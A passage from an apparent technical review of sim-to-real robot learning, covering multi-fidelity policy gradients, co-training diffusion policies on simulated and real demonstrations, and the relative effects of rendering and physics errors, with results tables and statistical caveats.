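The correlation between paired runs falls as they drift apart. One remedy is to reset the simulated run to the target run's state every few steps. Liu and colleagues tested this on the Hopper and found that it can strengthen the correlation. It sped up early learning at 1.2 times normal friction, but at half normal friction it led to lower returns than ordinary MFPG in the second half of training. They left it out of their main experiments.

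The harm probably comes from bias. The twins now keep returning to states that the target robot visited, while the extra simulated episodes follow the simulator's physics. The two groups therefore have different averages, and S − m no longer averages zero. In the speed example, suppose the extra simulated episodes average 2.20 but the twins, after these resets, would average 2.05 in the long run. With c = −0.9, the estimate would be too high by 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135. Its square, 0.018, is nearly twice the squared error from using the 100 target episodes alone. Collecting more episodes would not reduce this bias.

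Some of the same researchers later decided that the trade was worthwhile. *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) extends MFPG to PPO, which learns from short stretches of experience instead of whole episodes. An earlier attempt that simply replaced REINFORCE with PPO had sometimes done worse than PPO on target data alone. The new version regularly resets the paired simulator runs to recorded target states, even though this introduces some bias. It also sets c to zero when its estimates are too uncertain to justify using the simulator.

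Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues tested it on simulated walking robots, using a simplified simulator to supply easily collected data. The method beat target-only PPO in nearly all settings and was never clearly worse. In the hardest task, a humanoid walking over rough terrain, it did as well at the smallest data budgets as PPO did with 16 times as much target data. Most of the other methods that used simulator data did well only where a policy trained in the simulator already transferred to the target environment.

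They also ran it on a physical robot arm, where it learned stably with only four real episodes per update and no human demonstrations. The original MFPG paper had no hardware experiment. Events such as grasping happened at different moments in the simulator and in reality, so the correlation between individual steps was only about 0.17, which would remove 3% of the variance. When they added up the scores over each episode, the timing mattered less and the correlation rose to about 0.6, enough to remove 36%. Estimating c afresh from four pairs would cancel that gain, since by Szechtman's formula the correlation would have to be above 0.71. The learner therefore smooths its estimates of c over successive updates.

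## Pushing a block with simulated and real demonstrations

Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues trained their robot arm by trial and error. In imitation learning, a policy instead learns to copy demonstrations and needs no reward. A person can demonstrate a task on the real robot by remote control, but this is slow, while a planning program can produce thousands of demonstrations in a simulator. Co-training means training one policy on both kinds of demonstration. The simulator's error affects imitation learning differently from trial-and-error learning, because the actions in each simulated demonstration work under the simulator's physics but may be wrong on the real robot.

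Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, studied co-training in detail on a single task. A robot arm holds a cylinder upright and uses it to push a flat T-shaped block across a table to a marked position and angle. The policy receives the cylinder's pose and images from an overhead camera and a wrist camera, and it outputs the cylinder's next target position on the table. The arm never grips the block, so the block's motion depends on where the cylinder touches it and on friction with the table.

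A person collected 10, 50 or 150 demonstrations on the real robot, and a planner generated 500 or 2,000 in the simulator. The simulated images differ from the real ones in lighting, colours and camera positions. The simulated physics is quasistatic, meaning it ignores momentum, so the block stops the instant the cylinder does. The planner's movements are also close to optimal, unlike the person's.

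### Imitation with a diffusion policy

In imitation learning, a network learns to predict from images what the demonstrator did. A demonstrator may go around the block to the left on one occasion and to the right on another, and a network that predicts the average of these movements would drive straight into the block. Diffusion policies avoid this by learning to sample from the demonstrated movements. The project page *Diffusion Policy* shows the method on a similar pushing task.

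To train a diffusion policy, the learner takes a short sequence of actions from a demonstration and adds random noise to it, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that the original movement is unrecognisable. The network receives the noisy sequence, the noise level and the camera images, and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. To act, the robot starts with a sequence of pure noise and removes the predicted noise over several steps until a clean movement remains. It carries out the first part of the movement, takes new camera images and repeats the process.

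Co-training changes only the examples the network sees. Each one comes from the real demonstrations with probability α, the mixing ratio, and otherwise from the simulated ones. On average the network therefore minimises

α × (loss on real demonstrations) + (1 − α) × (loss on simulated demonstrations).

Training uses only real demonstrations when α = 1 and only simulated ones when α = 0. Combining 50 real and 2,000 simulated demonstrations without adjustment gives α = 50/2,050, or about 0.024, which Wei and colleagues call the natural mixing ratio. With α = 0.25, each real demonstration appears in training about 13 times as often as each simulated one.

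### Results on the real robot

Wei and colleagues gave each policy 20 trials of up to 90 seconds on the real robot, using the same 20 starting positions for every policy. A trial counted as a success if a person operating the robot would have left the block where it ended up. Policies trained only on real demonstrations succeeded in 2 of 20 trials with 10 demonstrations, 10 with 50, and 20 with 150. The best co-trained policies succeeded in 14 trials with 10 real demonstrations and 19 with 50. With 150, co-training could not improve on a perfect score and did slightly worse, though the difference was within the margin of error.

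So 10 real demonstrations plus simulated data worked better than 50 real demonstrations alone, and 50 plus simulated data worked nearly as well as 150 alone. With simulated data, the person needed to give roughly 100 fewer demonstrations in this task.

With only 20 trials per score, a policy with a true success rate of 86% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding every time, so the perfect score with 150 demonstrations doesn't show that the task was solved. The best co-trained scores are also the highest of eight mixtures, which combined two amounts of simulated data with four mixing ratios. If all eight had a true success rate of 85%, the best would typically score 19 out of 20. This selection can't explain the gains, because co-training beat target-only training at every mixing ratio with 10 and with 50 real demonstrations. But the error bars leave out the variation between training runs,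 which was large for the simulated robots in earlier sections.

The mixing ratio mattered most when there were only 10 real demonstrations. Success fell almost abruptly as α approached zero, so even a small share of real data made a large difference. Increasing the number of simulated demonstrations from 500 to 2,000 never hurt noticeably and made the results less sensitive to the mixing ratio. Training on simulated data first and then on real data did worse than mixing them. Training a co-trained policy further on the real demonstrations didn't consistently help.

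Co-training helped less in *BIFROST* (2026), which tested a similar real pushing task with a low-cost arm whose friction, contacts and motor noise differed from the simulator's. Imitation with co-training was only marginally better than target-only training. On another task with the same arm, co-training by reinforcement learning from recorded data had a larger error than simulator-only training. Unlike imitation, this method computes value estimates from other value estimates, and the paper attributes the larger error to doing so across mismatched environments.

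### The plateau and the power law

Wei and colleagues repeated the study with a second simulator in place of the real robot, so they could run 200 trials per policy and control each difference between the simulators separately. The second simulator uses the physics engine Drake, which includes momentum, and has warm lighting and shadows. A person again supplied the target demonstrations by remote control. A trial succeeded if the block ended within 1.5 centimetres and 3.5 degrees of its goal in 75 seconds.

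The results mostly matched those on the real robot. However, co-training also helped with 150 target demonstrations, so the real-robot test may simply have been too easy to show a gain at that point. The gains with 10 and 50 target demonstrations were smaller than on the real robot. Success rose as the simulated demonstrations increased from 100 to 4,000 but eventually levelled off, at a higher rate when there were more target demonstrations. The project page, *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining for Diffusion Policies*, shows a policy trained on 50 target and 4,000 simulated demonstrations that succeeded in 162 of 200 trials, or 81%.

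The network's errors on target demonstrations it had not seen in training followed a more regular pattern. If S is the number of simulated demonstrations and T the number of target demonstrations, the loss is roughly proportional to

S^(−0.332) × T^(−0.397).

Wei and colleagues also fitted a formula for the squared error of the finished movements, after the policy has removed all the noise. Its exponents are −0.285 for S and −0.587 for T. The table shows how ten times more data of each kind changes both errors.

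| Error on unseen target demonstrations | Ten times more simulated data | Ten times more target data |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | multiplied by 0.47 | multiplied by 0.40 |
| Squared error of finished movements | multiplied by 0.52 | multiplied by 0.26 |

Using about 16 times as much simulated data improves the loss as much as using ten times as much target data, but achieving the same effect on the finished movements takes about 115 times as much simulated data. Wei and colleagues generated over 25,000 simulated demonstrations, so for a planner starting from 2,000, an increase to 32,000 is feasible, but a factor of 115 would require 230,000.

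The formulas fit well, explaining 94.5% and 97.5% of the variation, but they apply only to this setup. All the policies in the fit used the natural mixing ratio, with 100 to 4,000 simulated demonstrations and 10 to 150 target demonstrations. The error of the finished movements already seemed to flatten slightly at the upper end of these ranges. A power law keeps falling toward zero, so it implies that enough simulated data alone could remove all error, but the success rates had stopped rising. By the formula, going from 2,000 to 4,000 simulated demonstrations cuts the loss by about a fifth, which may improve success little if the remaining failures come at a few difficult moments, such as the last small adjustments of the block.

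### Differences in physics and in appearance

Using 50 target and 2,000 simulated demonstrations, Wei and colleagues then changed one aspect of the simulated data at a time. They recoloured the objects, moved the camera, gave the block the wrong centre of mass, made the planner push to the wrong goal, and replaced the T with six other shapes. They reported the best mixing ratio for each change.

Larger differences generally lowered success. Changes in the goal, the shape or the physics lowered it the most, and a shift in the average colour lowered it the least. Removing the physics gap completely, by generating the simulated data with the target's own physics, raised success by 15.5% (apparently in percentage points, since 15.5% of 200 trials is exactly 31). Moving the centre of mass of the 16.5-centimetre-tall block by as much as 6 centimetres affected success less than switching from perfect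 to quasistatic physics.

Here too, harm doesn't grow steadily with the size of the error. One possible reason is that once the simulated movements are wrong in their details, the policy has to learn those details from the target demonstrations, so further error in the simulator changes little. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They suggest that accurate physics may matter more than realistic images for tasks like pushing. The evidence for this is limited because, as they acknowledge, there is no common scale for comparing a shift in the centre of mass with a change in colour. They also expect accurate physics to matter less when the robot grips the object firmly. *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026), which compares simulator accuracy with human-like motion on another task, cites a study of simulator-only training in which rendering quality mattered more than contact parameters.

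### Telling simulation from reality

Perfect rendering, surprisingly, lowered success slightly when the simulated physics was wrong. It raised success when Wei and colleagues also matched the simulated physics to the target environment.

The two environments require different actions. Suppose that after a quick push the block slides another 5 millimetres in the target, while in the quasistatic simulator it stops at once. If the simulated images have a different tint, the network can learn to push up to the goal when it sees that tint and to stop 5 millimetres short when it doesn't. If the images are identical, the network is trained on two conflicting answers for the same input. At α = 0.25, three quarters of the examples contain the simulator's answer, so a diffusion policy that has learned both would use the wrong one in the target about three times out of four. If the physics is identical,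 the right action is the same in both environments, and a difference in appearance only makes it harder for the network to apply what it learned from one set of images to the other.

This is also why co-training can avoid the fixed bias of a pooled average, which gives a single number for both environments. A policy can give a different action in each environment, provided its input shows which one it is in.

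Wei and colleagues checked this by adding two numbers to the input that label each example as coming from the simulator or the target. When the simulator had wrong physics but perfect rendering, the label restored the lost performance. It also helped in the ordinary setup, where the images already differed. They then tried to strengthen the label's effect by pushing the policy's predictions further from those it would make without the label, but this did no better than co-training without a label. They recommend including the label without adjusting the predictions in this way.

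They also looked for this information inside the policies trained for the real robot, using probes, which are small classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activations. Probes on the network's encoding of the observation distinguished simulated from real examples 100% of the time in all four policies tested, which is unsurprising because the images look different. Probes on the activations just before the output were right 74% to 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network can't recover information that it discarded in an earlier layer, so these networks had kept it almost to the end.

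A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the policy uses it. The experiments with matched images and labels are better evidence of use, because they changed the information available to the network and measured the effect on success.

The policies' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Wei and colleagues tracked the block's distance from its goal over time in 200 runs of a policy co-trained at the natural ratio of 0.024. In the target simulator, the block approached the goal much as it did in the person's demonstrations, not the planner's, even though the planner supplied almost 98% of the training examples.

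### What the simulated demonstrations contribute

Even if a co-trained policy acts like the human demonstrator in the target, thousands of simulated planner demonstrations still help. Wei and colleagues propose that they cover block positions missing from the real data. With few real demonstrations, the robot soon pushes the block into a position that none of them covers, and the errors of a target-only policy compound. The simulated data include many more positions, and in these a roughly right action may be enough to bring the block back to positions the real demonstrations cover.

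To test this, they recorded the movements of a policy co-trained on 50 real and 500 simulated demonstrations, and looked up the three most similar training examples for each movement. On the real robot, most of these examples were real, though simulated ones predominated in some stretches. In the simulator, it was the other way round.

This comparison probably overstates how much the policy relies on real data. The similarity measure is partly based on the network's own encoding of the observation, in which simulated and real examples are perfectly separable, so an observation from the real robot tends to lie closer to real examples however the policy uses them. The mixing ratio of 0.75 also meant that the network was trained on each real demonstration 30 times as often as each simulated one. The stretches with mostly simulated neighbours are more informative because they appear despite both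 effects.

The gap-filling account fits the plateau, because once the simulated data cover all the positions missing from the real data, adding more helps little. It also explains why the best policy with 10 real demonstrations reached only 14 of 20, since so few demonstrations don't cover how the real block responds to every kind of push.

### Three regimes

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to explain when simulated demonstrations transfer. They start from the network that would minimise the co-training loss exactly. Its prediction is a weighted average of the predictions it would make from the target data alone and from the simulated data alone. The weight on the target data is proportional to the average match between the current input and the target demonstrations, multiplied by the mixing ratio. The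 weight on the simulated data is proportional to the average match between the current input and the simulated demonstrations, multiplied by one minus the mixing ratio. The two weights sum to one.

The match covers both the network's encoding of the observation and the partly denoised movement, so the weight depends on how the network has learned to represent simulated and real images. The table shows the formula's results for a mixing ratio of 0.1 and invented match values.

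| Regime | Match with target data | Match with simulated data | Weight on target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Aligned, target examples nearby | 1 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Aligned, target examples far away | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Overlapping | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

In the disjoint regime, the network encodes simulated and real scenes so differently that the policy acts as if it had been trained only on the target data. The simulated data neither help nor harm. In the overlapping regime, the encodings are the same, so the policy can't respond differently to the two environments. If the right actions differ, it often takes the one that is right in the simulator.

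In the useful case between these extremes, similar scenes have similar encodings in both environments, but the encodings still differ enough to identify the environment. Lei and colleagues call this structured representation alignment. The policy then relies mostly on target examples where they exist and on simulated examples elsewhere. Wei and colleagues proposed this kind of gap filling, and here it follows from the training loss.

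The formula describes an ideal network that fits its training data perfectly. Such a network would only reproduce demonstrated movements, whereas a good co-trained policy presumably adapts simulated movements to the real physics to some extent. Lei and colleagues therefore also ran a small experiment in which they knew the right answer for every input. They trained a network to map three input numbers to two output numbers, using about 30 target samples, which covered only part of the range, and about 3,000 source samples, which stood for the simulator. The two sets matched along two input directions, and they controlled the distance between the sets along the third.

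The network behaved as the theory predicts. When the source and target sets were far apart, it memorised the few target samples and learned nothing useful from the source. When the sets overlapped almost completely, its outputs scattered between the target's answers and the source's. At a moderate distance, it reproduced the target's pattern closely, even in regions with no target samples, where it kept the shift between the two environments instead of copying the source's answers.

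The distance between the sets explained about 50% of the variation in the error, and the mixing ratio explained about 20%. Changing the mixing ratio had almost no effect when the sets were far apart or overlapped. These percentages depend on the range of distances and ratios the experimenters chose, so other ranges could give a different split. They also come from a problem with five numbers, and Lei and colleagues did not measure the equivalent shares for a robot.

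### Evidence from robot tasks

In their robot experiments, Lei and colleagues could not set the distance between encodings directly, because the network learns its own encodings. Instead, they measured the distance between the simulated and target encodings in each trained policy. They trained policies on three tasks: fitting a nut, hanging up a mug and putting a mug away. Each task had 50 target demonstrations by a person and about 3,000 simulated ones, which a program generated by adapting human demonstrations. They varied the mixing ratio from 0 to 1 and used both real and simulated targets.

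Policies with closer encodings usually succeeded more often, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. The exception was when the physics differed but the images looked alike, where the correlation could be negative. On two of the three tasks, success in this setting was also lower than when both the physics and the images differed, which agrees with the pushing study.

The correlations don't show that closer encodings cause success. The policies differed in their mixing ratio, which affects the encodings but also affects success in other ways, such as by changing how often the network trains on real data. A policy trained on hardly any real data would have both poorly matched encodings and a low success rate, even if neither caused the other.

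One experiment trained the network to keep its encodings of the two environments further apart. Success dropped on all three tasks, from an average of 52% to 47%. If each figure comes from 200 trials, as in the paper's other simulated tests, the overall drop is a little under two standard errors. In other simulated runs, an added training term pulled the encodings together. A moderate pull kept the environments distinguishable, but a strong one made them hard to tell apart, and closer encodings then went with lower success. Both results support the theory, although the extra training terms may have affected the policies in other ways too.

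Lei and colleagues tested existing remedies on a real robot. One is optimal transport, based on *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which matches simulated encodings with real ones and trains the network to reduce the distance between them. Another is adversarial alignment, which trains the network to produce encodings that a classifier can't identify as simulated or real. They also tested the environment label, both alone and combined with adversarial alignment, so that the network brings the encodings together but still has information about which environment it is in. The table sums their results over the three tasks, with 30 trials for each task at each mixing ratio.

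| Method | Success at the best of three mixing ratios for each task | Success averaged over the three ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Target-only | 28% | not applicable |
| Co-training | 51% | 39% |
| Co-training with optimal transport | 48% | 39% |
| Co-training with adversarial alignment | 48% | 38% |
| Co-training with label | 51% | 40% |
| Co-training with label and adversarial alignment | 62% | 52% |
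| The same, halfway to the unlabelled prediction | 70% | 54% |

Neither alignment nor the label improved on plain co-training by itself, but the two together did, as the theory predicts. In the last row, the robot's movement is the average of the predictions with and without the label, which draws more on the simulator. Wei and colleagues tried the opposite, exaggerating the difference between the two predictions, and found that it didn't help.

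The first column overstates the performance of every method except target-only training, because the best ratio was picked after seeing the results. In the second column, the gain from plain co-training is about 11 percentage points instead of 23. At a ratio of 0.3, plain co-training put the mug away in 7 of 30 trials, compared with 8 for target-only training.

Lei and colleagues suggest searching for the mixing ratio between the natural ratio and the square root of the number of target demonstrations divided by the number of simulated ones. With 50 target and 3,000 simulated demonstrations, that range is 0.016 to 0.13. They advise trying higher ratios if the gap between the simulator and the target environment is large. For the pushing task, with 50 target and 2,000 simulated demonstrations, the range is 0.024 to 0.16.

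In *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) found a best ratio of 0.25 for that task, slightly above the range. Their own method makes the ratio less important by training on simulated movements only when the noise is strong enough that a classifier can hardly tell them from target movements. At high noise, only the broad plan of a movement is still visible, such as which side of the block to push, and simulated and target demonstrations share it. At low noise, the network learns the fine details of contact, which differ between the environments.

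With the same 50 target and 2,000 simulated demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 87% of 200 trials when one noise threshold applied to all the simulated data, and in 93.5% when each piece of a simulated movement had its own threshold. Both rates were higher than the best co-trained policy's. Adding simulated data at the lowest noise levels didn't help. With 10 and with 50 target demonstrations, the method beat co-training at almost every amount of simulated data tested, but not with 50 target and 4,000 simulated demonstrations. It doesn't yet deal with differences between the simulated and target images, so the network still has to learn from both at once.

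## Sorting objects from a moving belt

In the pushing task, the simulated demonstrations had both the wrong physics and movements unlike a person's. *Getting Out and Getting Back*, by researchers at the robotics company Industrial Next, separates these errors in a harder task. A robot hand picks objects off a moving conveyor belt and drops them into bins by colour.

A person first demonstrated the task 100 times on the real robot, controlling its fingers with a sensor glove. The researchers then generated four sets of about 1,500 simulated demonstrations. The sets differed in the accuracy of the simulated world and in the source of the movements. In every set they kept only the demonstrations in which the hand picked up the object and put it in the right bin.

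### Calibrated worlds and human movements

For the calibrated world, the researchers measured the camera lenses and positions, located the belt relative to the robot, and adjusted the simulated arm and hand until they responded to commands like the real ones, including delays. For the uncalibrated world, they used a tape measure, nominal specifications and default settings. As a result, its head camera was 30 millimetres from the calibrated position, and its belt was 14 millimetres too low and a few centimetres off horizontally. Both worlds had the same renderer, object masses and contact settings.

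Human-derived movements came from a program that adapts recorded human demonstrations to new object positions and belt speeds. Planned movements came from software that chooses a grasp and computes a collision-free route to it, without using human demonstrations.

Each policy had 50 trials on the real robot. In 24 of them, the conditions matched the real demonstrations. The other 26 had red lighting, a faster belt, unfamiliar objects or all three, which only the simulated demonstrations covered.

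| Training data | Familiar conditions (24 trials) | Changed conditions (26 trials) | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real demonstrations only | 16 | 10 | 52% |
| With uncalibrated world, planned movements | 18 | 11 | 58% |
| With uncalibrated world, human-derived movements | 20 | 14 | 68% |
| With calibrated world, planned movements | 21 | 17 | 76% |
| With calibrated world, human-derived movements | 23 | 20 | 86% |

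Every co-trained policy beat the policy trained only on target data. Calibrating the simulated world raised the success rate by 18 percentage points on average, and using human-derived movements raised it by 10. Calibration added about 23 points in the changed conditions and 13 in the familiar ones.

Many of the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers describe the differences as trends. The 34-point gap between the best policy and target-only training is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the trials. The 6-point gain from the crudest simulated data could easily be due to chance. The evidence for ranking calibration above human-derived movements is also weak. It comes entirely from the two middle policies, which scored 76% and 68%, a difference of four trials out of 50, or less than one standard error. None of these calculations includes the variation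 between training runs.

The researchers changed the cameras, the positions and the robot's responses together, so the experiment can't show which part of the calibration mattered. Any of them could. A network that learns from a misplaced simulated camera will misjudge where the real object is. If the belt moves at 20 centimetres per second and the real hand closes 50 milliseconds later than the simulated one, the object will have moved a centimetre further by the time the fingers close.

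The researchers had expected human-derived movements to matter mainly when the simulated world was inaccurate, but these movements added five successes in both worlds. They took this as a sign that their calibration was still not good enough, so they used a video model to make the simulated images look more like real ones. They then trained on only 25 real and 75 simulated demonstrations. Policies trained with planned movements and policies trained with human-derived movements each succeeded in 17 of 24 familiar trials, compared with 16 for a policy trained on 100 real demonstrations alone. The tie is weak support for their expectation, because a 10-point advantage would be only two or three trials out of 24.

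### Pre-trained models

The researchers also tested two foundation models, which had learned from demonstrations of many tasks before training on the new one. One was their company's own, and the other was π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. The table shows overall success in the same 50 trials.

| Training data for the belt task | Trained from scratch | Company's pre-trained model | π0.5 |
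|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real demonstrations | 52% | 56% | 38% |
| 1,000 real demonstrations | not tested | 82% | 88% |
| 100 real, with uncalibrated world and planned movements | 58% | 80% | not tested |
| 100 real, with calibrated world and human-derived movements | 86% | 90% | not tested |

Pre-training alone did not make up for scarce real data, but it made crude simulated data much more useful. Data from the uncalibrated world with planned movements added 24 points to the company's model and 6 to the policy trained from scratch. With 100 real demonstrations and the best simulated data, the company's model did at least as well as it did with 1,000 real demonstrations. The company stands to gain from this result, and the comparison needs repeating with a model that other researchers can train, such as π0.5.

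### Movements that only the simulator taught

The policies sometimes changed how they moved mid-trial. In one trial, a policy co-trained on the crudest data reached for an object as a person would and missed. It then swung the hand quickly backwards along the belt and caught the object. The real demonstrations contain few such recoveries because the researchers had discarded failed attempts. The fast, direct movement is typical of the planner. This agrees with the gap filling that Wei and colleagues proposed for pushing.

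A simulated movement succeeds on the real robot only if it has about the same effect there, which may be why calibration helped most in conditions missing from the real data. The policy also has to return afterwards to situations that the real data cover. In some trials, mainly with the crudest simulated data, the hand grasped the object but then failed to release it or drifted past the bin. To make the switch from simulated to real behavior easier to see, the researchers trained a policy on only 10 real demonstrations and the crudest simulated set. In the trial they show, the hand picked up the object with a two-finger pinch, as the planner does, and did not release it.

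The researchers chose these trials by hand, so the trials illustrate the explanation but don't test it. They also tried to trace each movement to the most similar training examples. This method sometimes matched movements to the simulated data even when the policy had learned from real demonstrations alone. Wei and colleagues used a similar measure to trace the pushing policy, so their tracing may have the same weakness.

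### Loosely and closely matched simulations

The uncalibrated world still had the right robot, objects and task. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested data that matched much less closely. The tests used a robot arm in a kitchen, with 50 real demonstrations per task, and a humanoid robot at a table, with 20.

Their loosely matched data came from simulations developed independently of the real tasks: 60,000 demonstrations for the arm and 10,000 for the humanoid. The scenes, objects and physical parameters differed from the real ones. Three of the arm's 20 simulated tasks corresponded to its real tasks, but none of the humanoid's did. For the closely matched data, they built simulations with the same goal, types of object and furniture, and roughly the same camera view as the real tasks, but didn't try to copy the exact objects or measure the physics.

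| Task | Real only | With loosely matched data | With closely matched data | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: counter to sink | 44% | 58% | 67% | 72% |
| Arm: counter to cabinet | 38% | 53% | 72% | 72% |
| Arm: close a cabinet door | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Humanoid: move a cup | 65% | 80% | 95% | 85% |
| Humanoid: move a milk carton | 50% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Humanoid: pour a ball into a bowl | 65% | 70% | 85% | 90% |

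Average success rose from 45% to 74% with the loosely matched data, 81% with the closely matched data and 83% with both. (The paper gives 77% for the loosely matched data, which doesn't match its six task results.) The cabinet door accounts for a large part of these gains. Without it, the loosely matched data raise the average by 16 points and the closely matched data by 25.

Even loosely matched simulated data can therefore help when real demonstrations are this scarce. Closely matched data did better than loosely matched data on four tasks, worse on one and equally well on the door task. The loosely matched sets were larger, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of match quality from the effect of the amount of data.

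When Maddukuri and colleagues rendered the closely matched data from the simulator's default viewpoint instead of one aligned with the real camera, success fell from 67% to 56% on the sink task and from 95% to 70% on the humanoid's cup task. The lower rates were still above those of target-only training. The alignment did not have to be exact, since the simulator didn't reproduce the fisheye lens of the humanoid's real camera.

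The cup task also shows that a poorly chosen mixing ratio can cause harm. With 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, the best ratio was 1% real data, just below the natural ratio of about 2%. At lower ratios, success fell to as little as 60%, slightly under the 65% from real data alone. In one study of the pushing task, the best ratio was 25% real data, so an engineer can't safely copy the ratio from another task.

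### Co-training that did not help

Harm is rare in the published robot experiments. Lei and colleagues tested plain co-training and three variants on three real tasks at three mixing ratios, for a total of 36 combinations. Four did worse than target-only training and four tied with it. The four that did worse fell short by at most two successes out of 30, a difference that chance could easily explain.

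In *Zero-HLM* (2026), adding real demonstrations to simulated ones did not help a humanoid robot on a task that required walking and handling objects. A policy trained on 100 real and 400 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 45% of 20 trials, and one trained on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 55%. A policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations alone did better than either. The paper suggests that the remaining difference between real and simulated images limited co-training.

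Lei and colleagues' theory offers a possible explanation. A policy trained only in simulation processes real images as if they were simulated, so it uses everything it learned there. A policy also trained on 100 real demonstrations can distinguish real images from simulated ones and rely mostly on the real demonstrations, even where there are too few of them. If the two kinds of image differ enough, the network learns little from the simulated data that it can use in reality.

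The learning method can also limit success. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) compares several imitation methods trained on different mixtures of real and simulated data. Adding more simulated data to an even mixture raised the success of a diffusion policy from 60% to 80% on one task and from 30% to 50% on another. Another method, ACT, failed every time on both tasks with every mixture, including real data alone.

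In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained 89 policies with five kinds of extra data: images paired with text, written descriptions of robot movements, demonstrations by other robots, videos of people, and robot actions converted into discrete codes. None of these data came from a simulator, so the results don't directly show how wrong simulated physics affects learning, but the effect of the extra data similarly depended on what the target data already covered.

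None of the sources changed success by a statistically significant amount on tasks that the target robot's own data covered. Several improved success on new tasks and under changed lighting, backgrounds and camera settings, but one form of action code reduced success on new tasks. Codes extracted from videos helped when the target robot had little data, and the benefit shrank as its data grew.

Demonstrations by other robots are the closest equivalent to an inaccurate simulator, because the same command moves a different arm differently. They helped most when the policy trained on them first and then only on the target robot's data. In the pushing task, training on simulated data and then on real data did worse than mixing the two. Lin and colleagues had 523 hours of data from the target robot, which may be enough to correct what the policy learned from other robots, while fifty demonstrations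 of pushing may be too few.

### Rendering against physics

The pushing study suggested that wrong physics may do more damage than unrealistic images. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, reached the opposite ranking. They fine-tuned a pre-trained model on 100 simulated demonstrations of each of five two-armed tabletop tasks, then ran it on the real robot without training it on any real demonstrations of these tasks.

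The researchers lowered the rendering quality in two steps. The lowest setting left out ray tracing, which computes realistic light and shadow by following individual rays. In a separate test, they kept the best rendering but made the physics very unrealistic. They cut gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 metres per second squared, so a dropped cup would fall only about 2.5 centimetres in the first second. They also cut friction from 0.5 to 0.001 and made objects bounce slightly.

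The table gives success on the real robot, calculated from their counts. Each figure comes from 260 trials, or 520 for the cup.

| Task | Best rendering, normal physics | Medium rendering | Low rendering | Extreme physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 50% | 46% | 13% | 40% |
| Put a cup on a coaster | 41% | 23% | 15% | 36% |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 12% | 8% | 0% | 3% |
| Stack two bowls | 63% | 55% | 42% | 59% |
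| Pick up two bottles | 24% | 19% | 6% | 12% |
| Average | 38% | 30% | 15% | 30% |

Low-quality rendering reduced performance more than extreme physics errors did on every task. On average, making gravity almost 200 times too weak and removing nearly all friction reduced performance no more than switching from the best rendering to the medium setting.

The type of contact probably explains part of the disagreement with the pushing study. Jin and colleagues' policy outputs target angles for the robot's joints, and a firmly held object moves with the hand almost regardless of its weight. A pushed block slides and turns according to friction, so the correct push depends on the physics. Jin and colleagues' results fit this account fairly well. Extreme physics removed about half of the successes with the bottles and three quarters of those with the hammer, which the robot has to hold while it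 strikes, but only 6% of those with the bowls. Wei and colleagues had predicted less sensitivity to physics when the robot has a firm grip. Cheng and colleagues likewise assume that the visual gap is larger than the physics gap in slow grasping tasks learned from human demonstrations, although they don't test this by varying the physics.

The two studies also differ in their use of real data. In the pushing study, the network learned what the target environment looked like from 50 real demonstrations, and a visible difference between the two environments could even help it choose the right action. Jin and colleagues' model had no real demonstrations, so when the rendering was poor, real images were unlike anything it had seen in the simulator. Having no correct movements to learn from should also have made wrong physics more harmful, yet physics still had a smaller effect than rendering.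 Repeating the extreme-physics test on the pushing task, with and without real demonstrations, would show whether contact or real data matters more.

The belt experiment doesn't settle the question, because its two worlds shared their renderer and contact settings and differed in camera geometry, object positions and the robot's response to commands. These errors are not clearly rendering or contact errors, and other studies, including Maddukuri and colleagues' result on camera position, suggest that they matter. Jin and colleagues tested domain randomization, which varies the simulator's settings during training so that the policy works across a range of conditions. Average real-world success was 7% without randomization, 13% with varied lighting, 15% with varied background textures, 21% with the camera moved by up to a centimetre, and 27% with the table height changed by up to 3 centimetres.

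## Legged robots trained entirely in simulation

Simulator-only training works much better for walking than it did for Jin and colleagues' tabletop tasks. Engineers now routinely train walking policies in simulation and run them unchanged on real robots, although their simulators get the motors and the contact between foot and ground partly wrong. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) describe one procedure they used on three four-legged robots and ten other machines.

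Training only on the physical robot is a weak baseline. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, estimate that learning complex skills on hardware would take weeks or months of continuous operation. Almost any simulator improves on that, so engineers mainly want to know which simulator errors make the robot fall and how much the remaining errors degrade its performance.

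### From simulator to robot

Most projects follow roughly the same steps:

1. The engineer describes the robot's body to the simulator: the size, mass and joints of every part. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, took apart a Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, and weighed the pieces.
2. The engineer models the motors, which don't deliver the commanded torque instantly or exactly. Some engineers measure the delays, friction and torque limits and write them into formulas. Others record the real motors and train a small network to predict their torque.
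3. Thousands of simulated copies of the robot practise at the same time. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes a typical setup, with 4,096 copies on one graphics processor.
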